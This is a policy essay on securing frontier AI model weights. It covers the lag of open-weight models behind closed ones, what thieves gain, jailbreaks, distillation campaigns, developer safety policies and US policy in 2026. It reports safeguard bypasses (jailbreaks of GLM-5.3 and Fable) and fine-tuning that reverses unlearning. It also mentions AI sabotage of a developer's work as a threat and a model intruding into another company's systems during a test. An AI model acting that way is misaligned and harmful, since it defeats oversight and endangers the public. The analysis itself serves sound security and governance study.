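Under the strict test, the wait for an open equivalent to a closed model is at least as long as the lag in the relevant domain where open models are furthest behind. If they are four months behind in biology and six and a half in hacking, the wait is at least six and a half months. It may be longer, because the open model that leads in one domain may not lead in the other. For example, GLM-5.3 led in hacking in October, while Kimi K3.1 Pro led overall in December.

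By then the developer will usually have a better model. At its earlier pace of about one new model every four and a half months, Anthropic would have released at least one successor during the wait. A leading company's best model can pass only if open models catch up completely.

Open-weight models do eventually catch up with older closed models, at least on general scores. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro had overtaken it by early November. A small closed model can already have an open-weight match when it is released. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 and the much smaller GPT-5.4 Nano in March 2026, and Epoch AI scores them at 156 and 146. Kimi K2.5, which scores 148, had been available to download since January. If dangerous capabilities followed the same pattern as general scores, Kimi K2.5 would have counted as equivalent to GPT-5.4 Nano on the day Nano was released,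 but not to GPT-5.4.

### Comparing models after fine-tuning

Most of these scores are for models as their developers released them. But someone who wants to misuse a public model can fine-tune it first, and a thief can do the same to a stolen one, so a fair comparison would test both models after fine-tuning.

Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. This difference is important when people use Claude through Anthropic, but it matters much less for theft, since a thief can remove the safeguards.

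Tests that leave refusals in place can make a closed model look less dangerous than a stolen copy would be. CAISI turned off the closed models' external filters when it measured their abilities, but it didn't test any model without its trained refusals. SaferAI couldn't finish its hacking test on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so consistently. If a developer counted those refusals as failures, it would wrongly conclude that a public model had caught up.

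The opposite mistake is to treat a public model's score at release as the most it can do. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and says every gain came from further training. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Z.ai took only two months to release the improved version. Because GLM-5.2's weights were already public, another skilled company could have tried something similar, and a comparison based on GLM-5.2's original score would have missed that possibility.

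A criminal gang probably couldn't run and fine-tune the largest open models, which takes a lot of computing power and expertise, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Restoring an ability that a developer has tried to remove can take far fewer resources. The *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed "unlearning", a technique meant to make a model lose dangerous knowledge.

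The comparison should specify who is tuning the models. A tester could assess what a small group with a few thousand dollars could do with the public model and with the stolen one, then do the same for a well-funded company. If the public model needed expensive training to catch up, the two models might be equivalent for the company but not for the small group.

An attacker's budget also has to cover running the model. AISI estimated that a long hacking run cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.6 at the developers' advertised prices. An attacker with a fixed budget could make nearly twice as many attempts with GLM-5.2, the open model, which might make up for a lower chance of success on each. But those prices include whatever profit the companies make, whereas a thief running stolen weights would pay only for hardware, so the real difference could be larger or smaller.

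Only the closed model's developer can easily run the full comparison, because it has its own weights and can download the public ones. But it also saves money if the two models come out equal, and it could get that result by putting less effort into tuning its own. An outside tester would have less reason to do that. CAISI has already tested closed models with their filters off, but for a full comparison the developer would also have to let CAISI fine-tune them.

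## What a thief gains from a model ahead of the public ones

A thief who steals a closed model's weights has abilities that nobody can download until open-weight models catch up. The earlier formula compared closed and public models at a single moment, so it can't show how the value of protecting the weights changes over a model's life.

### Months of lead

Suppose open-weight models match a closed model g months after training ends, and a thief takes the weights at month t. Then:

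thief's lead = g − t months, or zero if the public model is already out

Most published estimates of the gap fall between about three and seven months.

| Gap | Theft at month 1 | Theft at month 3 | Theft at month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 months of lead | None | None |
| 7 months | 6 months of lead | 4 months | 1 month |

If a thief steals a model one month into the gap before public models match it, the lead is two months when the gap is three months and six months when the gap is seven. A gap just over twice as long therefore triples the lead. If the thief needs a month to get the model running, the useful lead shrinks to one month or five.

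A developer can't know when a theft will happen. If the risk is the same every month, the average loss is:

expected lead lost = monthly chance of theft × g² ÷ 2

The gap is squared because a longer gap leaves more months in which a theft matters and makes each theft worth more. A seven-month gap is therefore about 5.4 times as bad as a three-month one.

In the running example, SL3 costs 3 units a year and cuts the yearly chance of theft by 10 percentage points, or about 0.8 points a month. Over a three-month gap, its benefit exceeds its cost if each month of a thief's lead would do more than 20 units of harm. Over a seven-month gap, the threshold falls to about 9 units.

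SL3 also becomes less valuable as the public model's release approaches. If each month of lead is worth 20 units, a developer that knew the gap exactly should drop SL3 a month and a half before the release. But developers don't know the gap exactly. Fortune (2026) described Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, as a Mythos-level model that came months ahead of schedule, and the next one could just as easily be late. Keeping SL3 until the public model is out is only about 0.2 units worse than perfect timing, so a developer has little reason to drop it earlier based on a forecast.

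A stolen model's lead over public ones does expire. In benchmarks that Moonshot published, Kimi K3 generally beat GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 but trailed Claude Fable 5, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. On those scores, a thief with Opus 4.8 had few capabilities by mid-July that weren't already public, while a thief with Fable 5 was still ahead. Fable 5 lost its lead in early November, when Kimi K3.1 Pro passed it on a general index.

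By then Anthropic had a newer model, and open-weight models had to catch up again. At the company's earlier pace of one new model every four and a half months, if open-weight models take seven months to catch up, Anthropic's newest model is always at least two and a half months ahead. If they take three months, the newest model is ahead for three months and then level for a month and a half until its successor arrives. During that last third of each cycle, a thief would find no finished model worth stealing, though a partly trained successor would probably be on the same systems.

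### What the months are worth to different thieves

A criminal group can do a lot in two months. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to leak it. At one software company, they used AI to go from first access to bulk data theft within hours, without needing stolen weights. All the hacking cases Anthropic describes involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its stronger Fable or Mythos models. In one case, the attackers used a victim's stolen access to an AI service for about three weeks.

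Criminals already get much of what they want from ordinary accounts, their own or other people's. Stolen weights would give them a stronger model that nobody could cut off, but they would have to find the hardware to run it. It would be worse if they posted the weights online, because everyone would then have the model months before public ones caught up.

A state has more use for a secret copy. The same report covers an espionage operation that Anthropic links to Russia, which targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Anthropic could see what the operators were doing and stop them because they were using Claude. With stolen weights, they could have worked unobserved. A state's gains can also outlast its lead over public models, since the operators copied more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency, and those will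 still be useful when the model they used is obsolete.

This is a weaker argument for SL3 than it seems, because SL3 isn't designed to stop a determined state. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) excludes states that specifically target the company from the scope of ASL-3 security, on the grounds that testing should confirm that the model wouldn't meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. If a model's lead would be valuable to a state, the developer probably needs SL4.

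A rival developer gains time. If it is seven months behind and steals the model at month 1, it can skip up to six months of work and build on the stolen model. That is worth a lot of money, but most of the harm to the public is indirect. For example, the rival could publish the weights, or other companies could cut corners to keep up.

### Hacking

A lead loses value fastest in hacking, because defenders, especially those with the same model, can fix the flaws an attacker would use.

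Suppose defenders have the model from month 0 and fix half of the remaining flaws every month. Measure the thief's gain so that one month with every flaw still open counts as 1. A thief who takes the model at month 1 gains 0.54 if public models catch up at month 3, and 0.71 if they catch up at month 7. The thief's lead is six months instead of two in the second case, but the gain is only about 31% larger because few flaws are left by the later months. If defenders had no access and fixed nothing, the gains would be 2 and 6.

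The halving rate is invented, and real repairs are less even. Many organisations install updates late or never, so some flaws would stay unpatched for as long as the stolen model stayed ahead of the public ones.

Claude Mythos Preview is the best real example of a lead in hacking. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) built an index from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can turn a known weakness into a working attack. It put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also found a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. At the time of Epoch AI's analysis, Mythos Preview was the only model to have completed one of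 the institute's two simulated networks, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend for leading models, and open-weight models lag behind leading models by roughly another four to seven months in hacking. Someone who stole it early might therefore have expected a lead of 11 to 14 months. That estimate was probably too long. The open-weight GLM-5.3 came out in August, four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and it can also build complete attacks on its own, though perhaps less reliably. Still, the calculation shows why an average gap is a poor guide after a sudden jump.

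Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws. After Anthropic gave selected organisations access, 21 organisations recorded 142% more serious vulnerabilities than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. But Anthropic also provided up to $100 million in usage credits, so the organisations may simply have searched harder. In curl, software that people had already checked very thoroughly, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

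A thief would therefore have gained the most advantage against systems with known but unfixed flaws. Epoch AI concluded that if these abilities became widely available, defenders would have to patch much faster to avoid a big increase in successful attacks. Anthropic's restricted release gave some defenders time to start patching faster. A theft in the first month would have taken away most of that time, so protecting a strong hacking model is unusually important in its early months.

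### Biology

Nobody can protect people from a new pathogen the way Mozilla protects Firefox users, by releasing a patch. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic required ASL-3 protections for models that help novices with biological and similar weapons, partly because it saw "no clear reason to expect an offsetting improvement in defensive capabilities". Anthropic left open whether hacking ability would need the same protections, since defenders might benefit from it too.

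The work is also slow. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that a model would contribute mostly by helping repeatedly with long, difficult processes. Suppose a group steals the weights at month 1 and needs a year, the time Anthropic allows attackers when it assesses this threshold. The group would finish at month 13, whereas waiting for a public model would have delayed it to month 15 with a three-month gap, or month 19 with a seven-month gap. The theft brings the danger forward by two months in the first case and six in the second, and since the later months are as dangerous as the earlier ones, the six-month lead is about three times as bad.

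Biological knowledge also stays useful after the thief loses the model, because anyone who has copied the instructions can keep using them even if police seize the thief's computers. If open-weight developers keep dangerous biology out of their training data, public models may not match the closed one in biology for years. In that case the lead has no clear end, and SL3 remains valuable even after open models have caught up in everything else.

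### AI research

A model that is good at AI research can help build a better one, so the thief may still be ahead after public models match the stolen one.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) treats a doubling of the pace of AI progress, if automation plausibly caused it, as one sign that a model has crossed the threshold for automating research. Suppose a thief steals such a model at month 1 and improves it at twice the normal pace. If open models match the original at month 3, the thief will by then be four months of ordinary progress beyond it, or twelve months if they match it at month 7. The thief's lead will be larger if each improved model speeds up work on the next.

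This requires chips and researchers, so it applies to states and rival developers much more than to criminals. It also assumes that the weights produce most of the speed-up, which Google doubts. But if the assumption is even half right, g − t badly understates what the thief gains, and strong security matters much more in the first weeks than in month 6.

In its 2025 tests, Anthropic allowed for a mild version of this by leaving some headroom below its thresholds, in case somebody stole a model in the months after testing and improved it enough to cross one. It admitted that such effects were very hard to estimate.

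### Jailbreaks and the insider exclusion

Someone with an ordinary account can try to reach a closed model's dangerous abilities by jailbreaking it instead of stealing its weights. In May 2025, Anthropic used this possibility to justify narrower weight security.

ASL-3 had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders, which Anthropic defines as people who have standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Insiders without that access remained in scope. The definition depends on access and not on who pays the person's salary, so it could include some staff at the cloud companies that host the models. Anthropic called the change a minor revision. It gave three reasons:

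- For weapons, it thought a universal jailbreak was likelier than a theft to cause mass misuse.
- Relatively few employees might be able to steal the weights, so they didn't change the risk much.
- For models that could do a junior AI researcher's job, the main danger was that the AI itself would sabotage the company's work, which doesn't depend on theft.

Later events give the first reason some support. According to Fortune, researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable's safeguards that exposed the hacking abilities of the underlying Mythos model, without anyone stealing the weights. The US government responded by temporarily putting export controls on both.

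But a jailbreak gives more limited access than a theft. Anthropic planned to strengthen its filters within days or weeks of discovering a jailbreak, and it notes that some jailbreaks make the model noticeably worse. A developer can't do anything about a stolen copy. If a typical jailbreak works for two weeks, and a thief takes the weights at month 1 and posts them online, the leak allows about as much unguarded use as 4 jailbreaks if public models catch up at month 3, or 13 if they catch up at month 7. So jailbreaks have to be several times as common as leaks to be the bigger problem. They probably are, since people find jailbreaks fairly often and nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of a closed model's weights.

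Anthropic's argument works well for mass misuse but less well for a small, patient group that keeps the weights to itself. In its report on activating ASL-3, Anthropic warns that stolen weights would allow the "persistent and unfettered access" that a long weapons project needs. A jailbreak that stops working after two weeks is much less useful for a year-long project.

The second reason is weaker still, because one employee is enough to carry out a theft. Having few potential thieves makes theft less likely, but it doesn't reduce the harm if one succeeds.

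Anthropic has since become stricter about insiders, at least in its recommendations to the industry. It thinks developers of models that automate AI research should make sure that even malicious employees with the highest level of access, including the chief executive, can't use the models to cause a catastrophe.

### Distillation

A rival developer has another option, distillation, and developers reported much more of it in 2026.

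In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, Anthropic was accusing seven companies and reporting higher numbers.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, by Anthropic's count | Period in 2026 |
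|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) goes further, calling distillation the core of the accused companies' development strategy and saying that Moonshot used a significant amount of Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 launched in June and Kimi K3 came out on 16 July, so Moonshot would have had less than seven weeks to collect the data and use it.

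Others dispute these claims. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported in July that researchers had pointed to a lack of evidence about Kimi K3, and that some credited its technical innovations. China's commerce ministry rejected the accusation and argued that distillation is common in both countries (CSET, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*). When OpenAI linked part of another campaign to Moonshot in September, it offered no hard evidence (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*). Anthropic has described its evidence in more detail, including account records that matched senior Moonshot employees. It seems likely that large-scale distillation took place, but it is much less clear how much of any model's ability came from it.

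Anthropic found in its own research that a distilled model can help people achieve dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking even when the exchanges collected to train it contain little about either. This happens because general reasoning improves performance on almost everything. The original model's safeguards don't carry over to the distilled one.

Copying still falls short of theft. The copier needs a good model of its own and the computing power to train it. The copy is usually weaker than the original. Even if Kimi K3 did learn from Fable 5, for example, it scored lower. Safeguards can also block the copying of particular abilities. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills before releasing GLM-5.3 but gave up because of the safeguards. It says Zhipu then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, which Zhipu thought were less well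 protected.

Distillers want the newest models, as thieves do. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

### Whether the other routes make weight security pointless

Protecting the weights achieves less if attackers can get the same ability through a jailbreak or distillation. It becomes pointless only if these routes are nearly certain to work and nearly as useful to them as theft. By the earlier arithmetic, SL3 is worth its cost unless these routes already allow more than 70 of the 100 units of harm that stolen weights would allow.

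How much a thief gains from the weights depends on who the thief is. Criminals who want help with routine hacking can get most of it from ordinary accounts, so they would gain little from stealing the weights. A group planning a biological weapon needs reliable help for months and would gain much more. A rival developer can distil the model without stealing it, by training its own model on the outputs, but the copy is inferior.

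Distillation also shrinks the gap for everyone if the copier publishes its model. Cutting the gap from seven months to five would remove about half of the expected lead lost to thieves, and so about half of weight security's value over the model's life.

If a developer makes distillation harder, its models stay ahead of public ones for longer. A thief then has more to gain from the weights, so the developer has more reason to protect them. Anthropic's current recommendations apply the same standard to misuse of a developer's products as to theft of its weights.

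Blocking distillation may be harder than protecting weights, because a company has to let millions of customers see its model's answers, while almost nobody needs a copy of the weights. The three US agencies advise companies to look for suspicious patterns of use, share information and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. An article in Just Security argues that companies' technical defences have proved insufficient and calls for sanctions. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, doubts that the United States can stop distillation.

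Before a developer releases a model, outsiders have no product to jailbreak or distil, so anyone who wants the model has to steal it or get help from an insider. A theft at this stage would also give the thief the longest lead over public models.

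## How relaxation affects competition between developers and states

Most of the calculations so far cover one developer at a time. But several companies usually have models of similar ability, and a thief can target whichever one protects its weights least.

### Two developers and one thief

Suppose two developers have equally dangerous models, and SL3 costs each of them 3 units a year, as in the running example. In 30% of years there is a thief who can beat SL2, and in 20% of years that thief can also beat SL3. The thief steals from the easier target, and the theft does 100 units of harm.

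| | B stays at SL2 | B moves to SL3 |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays at SL2** | Harm 30 + security 0 = 30 | Harm 30 + security 3 = 33 |
| **A moves to SL3** | Harm 30 + security 3 = 33 | Harm 20 + security 6 = 26 |

If only one developer pays for SL3, society is worse off than if neither does, because the thief steals from the other developer instead. If both pay, the total falls to 26.

Whether each developer will pay depends on how much of the harm it cares about. A developer that cares about all of it will pay 3 units to prevent 10, provided it trusts the other to do the same. A developer that cares only about its own losses will leave the other to pay unless it expects to bear at least 30% of the harm. Most of the harm from a biological weapon or a major cyberattack would fall on other people, so a purely commercial developer probably won't pay unless a law or binding agreement requires it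 to.

The table overstates the problem because thieves don't always know which company is weaker, and some want a particular company's model. If the two thefts are independent, A's move to SL3 cuts the chance of at least one theft from 51% to 44%, even if B does nothing. That reduction is worth 7 units, more than twice what the move costs.

Google's view is closer to the table. Its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind (2025), called security a collective-action problem, in which one company's measures lose much of their value to society if others don't adopt them. In its current framework, Google says its recommended security levels will work only if the whole field applies them, and are "of limited social utility if not."

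A company that believes this could campaign for common standards, as Google DeepMind did, or wait for others to act. Google has kept the option of waiting, since it can accept weaker security when similar models are no better protected. If every company waits, they all stay at SL2, even though each might prefer that they all strengthen their security.

### Why Anthropic changed its approach

Anthropic's earlier policy implied that the company would pause development if it couldn't protect a dangerous model well enough. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped that implication and separated what it will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

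Anthropic said it had implemented ASL-3 protections alone at a reasonable cost, but that stronger ones might be impossible without collective action. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Meanwhile, governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety.

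Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives his personal reasons for it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. People generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed thieves at the next thresholds, which Anthropic's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of crossing within two years. Karnofsky sees no plausible way to have that protection in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the company's work so severely that the effect would be similar. He thinks Anthropic would be making a mistake if it did this alone, because some companies not far behind would see a pause as an opportunity.

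Karnofsky also writes that under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced the company to slow down or stop, with great harm to itself and little benefit to the public. He felt enormous pressure to conclude from the company's tests that models were still below those thresholds, though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions. An exemption for models with a public equivalent would create a similar temptation to conclude that a model qualifies.

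The old policy led Anthropic to build up its security more aggressively, which Karnofsky thinks was good. But he worries that the focus on protecting weights, especially on limiting how fast data could leave, took effort away from many small, dull improvements that would have helped against other threats too.

### Criticism of the new policy

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI point out that Anthropic has reversed its starting position. Under its old policy, it started with strict requirements and could loosen them if competitors did less. Now it starts with looser requirements and will adopt stronger ones only if competitors do so or if it has a clear lead. This matters when each developer is waiting to see what the other does, as in the table.

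Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They argue that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation. But they became more favourable towards the policy as they studied it. They think it is better for a company to admit what it won't do than to maintain a promise it would break. They also note that if Anthropic had kept the old policy and relied on its escape clause, it would have had a reason to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot.

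The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz is more critical in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, where he regards the policy as a plan that the company can change whenever it likes. Anthropic promises to have a strong argument that its models are safe, but it also decides whether the argument is strong. Mowshowitz adds that its promises about competitors cover the case where Anthropic is well ahead and the case where all its competitors are careful. They don't cover the case he considers most likely, in which a strong competitor has worse protections.

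A company that publishes the weights of a leading model would be that kind of competitor. Mowshowitz presumes that no open-weight model could meet Anthropic's recommended standard even for known chemical and biological weapons. A single open release of a model that automates AI research would probably also cancel Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors.

The dispute is mainly about SL4 and above, so it has little bearing on whether a developer should keep SL3 for a model that already has a public equivalent.

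### Does theft speed up the race?

One argument for strong security is that it protects a developer's lead, so the developer can slow down rather than rush for fear of losing it. Google makes part of this argument when it warns that theft of a model that speeds up AI research could leave society less able to adapt to powerful AI and govern it.

A lead can give a developer time to slow down. Anthropic, for example, has promised to delay work on models that automate AI research if necessary, but the promise applies only if it has a significant lead. A rival that stole the model could erase that lead and release Anthropic from the promise.

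Suppose a developer is six months ahead and a theft would wipe out its lead. With a 30% chance of theft at SL2, it can expect to keep 4.2 months of that lead. With a 20% chance at SL3, it can expect to keep 4.8 months, or about 18 days more. The extra time makes the world safer only if the developer uses it to work on safety.

Security could also make a race worse. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which models how fast companies advance, cites earlier work by Armstrong and colleagues showing that the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be careful. Good security increases that value because the winner is less likely to lose its lead to theft. Suppose being first is worth 100 to a company if nobody steals its model and 40 if somebody does. Being first is then worth 82 on average at SL2 and 88 at SL3. In this example, moving from SL2 to SL3 raises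 the value of being first by about 7% and lengthens the expected lead by about 14%, which encourages racing but also leaves more time for caution.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats weight theft as a reason not to race, since a country or company that wins may not keep its advantage. It calls this reason inconclusive, partly because AI might help developers defend their weights reliably.

There is little direct evidence on either side, because no publicly confirmed theft of a closed model's weights has ended a lead. The distillation campaigns of 2026 are the closest comparison. They may have shortened American companies' leads, but nobody seems to have shown that the companies did less safety work as a result.

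*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how quickly to move towards a danger that threatens both. The firms find it harder to keep holding back when they can hide their capabilities. This is a good reason for developers to disclose what their AI systems can do, but they can publish test results and let outsiders examine a system while keeping its weights secure.

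The argument about racing supports protecting a developer's next model, but it doesn't apply to a model with a public equivalent, because theft can't erase a lead the developer has already lost.

### Does security hold careful developers back?

Karnofsky claims that a developer careful enough to protect against the strongest states would fall behind. This is plausible at that level of security, called SL5, where RAND thought some measures might take five years. Nobody has tested the claim, because no leading developer has tried to run its whole business at SL5.

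The fear of losing a race isn't a strong reason for a leading developer to drop security at about SL3. Anthropic met its own ASL-3 standard at what it considers a reasonable cost, and more than a year later open-weight developers still needed months to match its best models. A smaller company might find the standard harder to meet.

Another objection is that strict secrecy concentrates power. If only a handful of people can use or alter the most capable models, they may gain much influence over everyone else. Few people seem to have made this objection specifically to weight security, although advocates of open models often make a related point about markets. *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) credits open weights with promoting competition and letting businesses adapt models to specialised uses.

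Anthropic warns that automated research in fields such as energy, robotics and weapons could rapidly disrupt the global balance of power. The limits it recommends on insiders, including the chief executive, directly address concentration of power. Security against outside thieves doesn't, and could make it worse by ensuring that nobody else has the model.

Relaxing weight security would be a poor way to spread the power of AI more widely. It would help whoever is best at stealing weights, probably a state or a rival company, while hospitals, universities and small businesses would get nothing unless the thief published them. If an equivalent model is already public, the power it gives is already spread about as widely as the hardware to run it. Better ways to spread the power of stronger models include wider access for customers, outside oversight and deliberate open release.

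### Security against those outside a safety regime

For models that automate AI research, Anthropic recommends security against attackers outside a credible, industry-wide safety regime, so developers inside the regime could spend less on protecting themselves from one another.

The idea is that a theft between members would do the public little harm, because the thief would have to follow the same rules on misuse, monitoring and security as the developer it robbed. Members would still have commercial reasons to guard their models, but they could decide for themselves how much that protection was worth.

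The level of security members need then depends on the most capable hackers outside the regime. If the regime included all the leading states and their developers, the remaining threats might be criminal groups and smaller states, and security between SL3 and SL4 might be enough. If even one leading state stayed out, its intelligence agencies would still be a threat, and members would need SL4 or higher no matter how many companies had joined.

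The regime would be credible only if someone enforced it. Anthropic would ideally like third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough, and would like countries to harmonise their rules. It suggests that, until then, auditors and standards bodies could enforce high standards through voluntary arrangements.

The closest thing to such a regime in the United States is an accord that technology executives signed at the White House in September 2026. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the companies agreed to internal controls, independent audits and board oversight, and the government was considering whether to make the commitments binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, gives a less flattering account of the terms, in which companies should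 press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

Even with strict enforcement, the accord would not cover foreign states, the attackers that matter most for SL4. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that the leaders of six American companies had signed it, and that the president had rejected calls to cooperate with China on AI safety. The signatories might worry a little less about one another, but they would still have to defend against foreign states.

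### When an outsider publishes a strong model

Suppose most leading developers join a credible regime, and a company outside it then publishes a model as capable as theirs. Theft from either developer in the earlier table would no longer add any harm, so the only remaining cost would be security, which is 0 if neither developer pays for SL3, 3 if one does and 6 if both do. Considering only theft of those models, it would be best for neither to pay.

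The release would also make the regime harder to sustain. Members would be paying for safeguards and accepting delays while anyone outside could use the same capability without either. Some might leave, especially if they were losing customers to the free model.

But the members' stronger models would still need protection, possibly more than before. *Against racing to AGI* points out that AI may change how much expertise it takes to steal weights. If the public model is good at hacking, some attackers who couldn't previously beat SL2 or SL3 might now be able to. If, for example, the chance of theft rose from 30% to 50% at SL2 and from 20% to 30% at SL3, moving from SL2 to SL3 would reduce the chance by 20 percentage points instead of 10. That would make SL3 twice as valuable for a model that is still ahead.

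Defenders could use the public model too, and *Against racing to AGI* treats the balance between attack and defence as unknown. If attackers gain more from the model, its release could justify relaxing security for models it matches while tightening security for models it doesn't match.

### How the United States treated closed and open models in 2026

American policy has mostly dealt with who may use AI models, much less with how developers protect the weights. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order that set up voluntary cooperation between the government and developers of the most capable models. Developers may give trusted partners access for up to 30 days before release so that those partners can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026) notes that the order doesn't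 authorise a compulsory licence for developing or releasing a model. The order does list protecting intellectual property from theft as an aim, and it calls for cybersecurity and insider-risk requirements when the government itself gets early access.

Ten days later, after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards, the Commerce Department imposed a much stricter requirement only on Anthropic. The company now needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable or Mythos, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. On 26 June, Commerce exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The exemption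 didn't cover Fable 5.

These restrictions concerned remote use of models, not stolen weights. Reddie (2026) explains in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the weights of such models stay in the United States while people abroad use the models over the internet. The Commerce Department had previously advised companies that using software remotely didn't count as an export. Mayer Brown considers the department's new position unprecedented. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

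In August the US government finished a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities before release, but decided not to publish it. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reports that the framework covers only closed, state-of-the-art models that pose a risk to national security. The article suggests two reasons for leaving out open-weight models: anyone can remove their safeguards after a review, and the government wants American companies to publish more models that can compete with China's.

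MacCarthy objects that open models can also misbehave in ordinary use. Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 got into another company's systems during a test, and Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy thinks it makes no sense to test version 1.1 more rigorously than version 1.2. He would ban open models that fail a safety review, and he thinks the government could enforce much of the ban through American cloud companies and sites such as Hugging Face.

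The first part of this objection is persuasive. Testing a model is still worthwhile even if some users can remove its safeguards, because many others will use it as released. A ban would probably keep most businesses away from a dangerous model, but it wouldn't recover copies that people had already downloaded. MacCarthy accepts that US law can't easily reach offshore users and companies, and recommends cooperation with China. A ban imposed after publication would therefore be a weak reason for developers to treat the capability as secret again when deciding how to secure their weights.

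Congress was more concerned about Chinese models. In September it advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Two House committees followed with a report criticising the use of Chinese models by American companies such as Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor (Smalley, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, The Record, 20 November 2026).

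Airbnb and DoorDash did not need to steal the Chinese models they use. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, and that neither company had paid the Chinese developers. DoorDash estimated that replacing one of its models could take six months. The congressional committees worried about this kind of dependence, and about behaviour and security flaws that ordinary tests might miss.

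| US measure in 2026 | What it mainly concerns | Bearing on weight security |
|---|---|---|
| June executive order | Voluntary early access to strong models | Some, through requirements for the government's own early access |
| June letters to Anthropic | Foreign access to Mythos and Fable | None directly |
| August review framework | Testing closed models' hacking abilities before release | Apparently none directly |
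| September accord | Companies' internal controls and audits | Possible, if the controls cover theft |
| September bill | Promotion of American open models over Chinese ones | Indirect, if it leads to stronger open models |
| November House report | American use of Chinese open models, and distillation | Mostly indirect, through the capability gap |

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partner committee have two aims that could affect weight security in opposite ways. They want the United States to build a competitive open-weight alternative to Chinese models. If American companies did that, more closed models would soon have a public equivalent, and developers would have a better case for relaxing their protection. The committees also want to penalize those who illicitly extract capabilities from American models. If this kept closed models ahead for longer, their weights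 would be more worth stealing, and the case for relaxing protection would be weaker.
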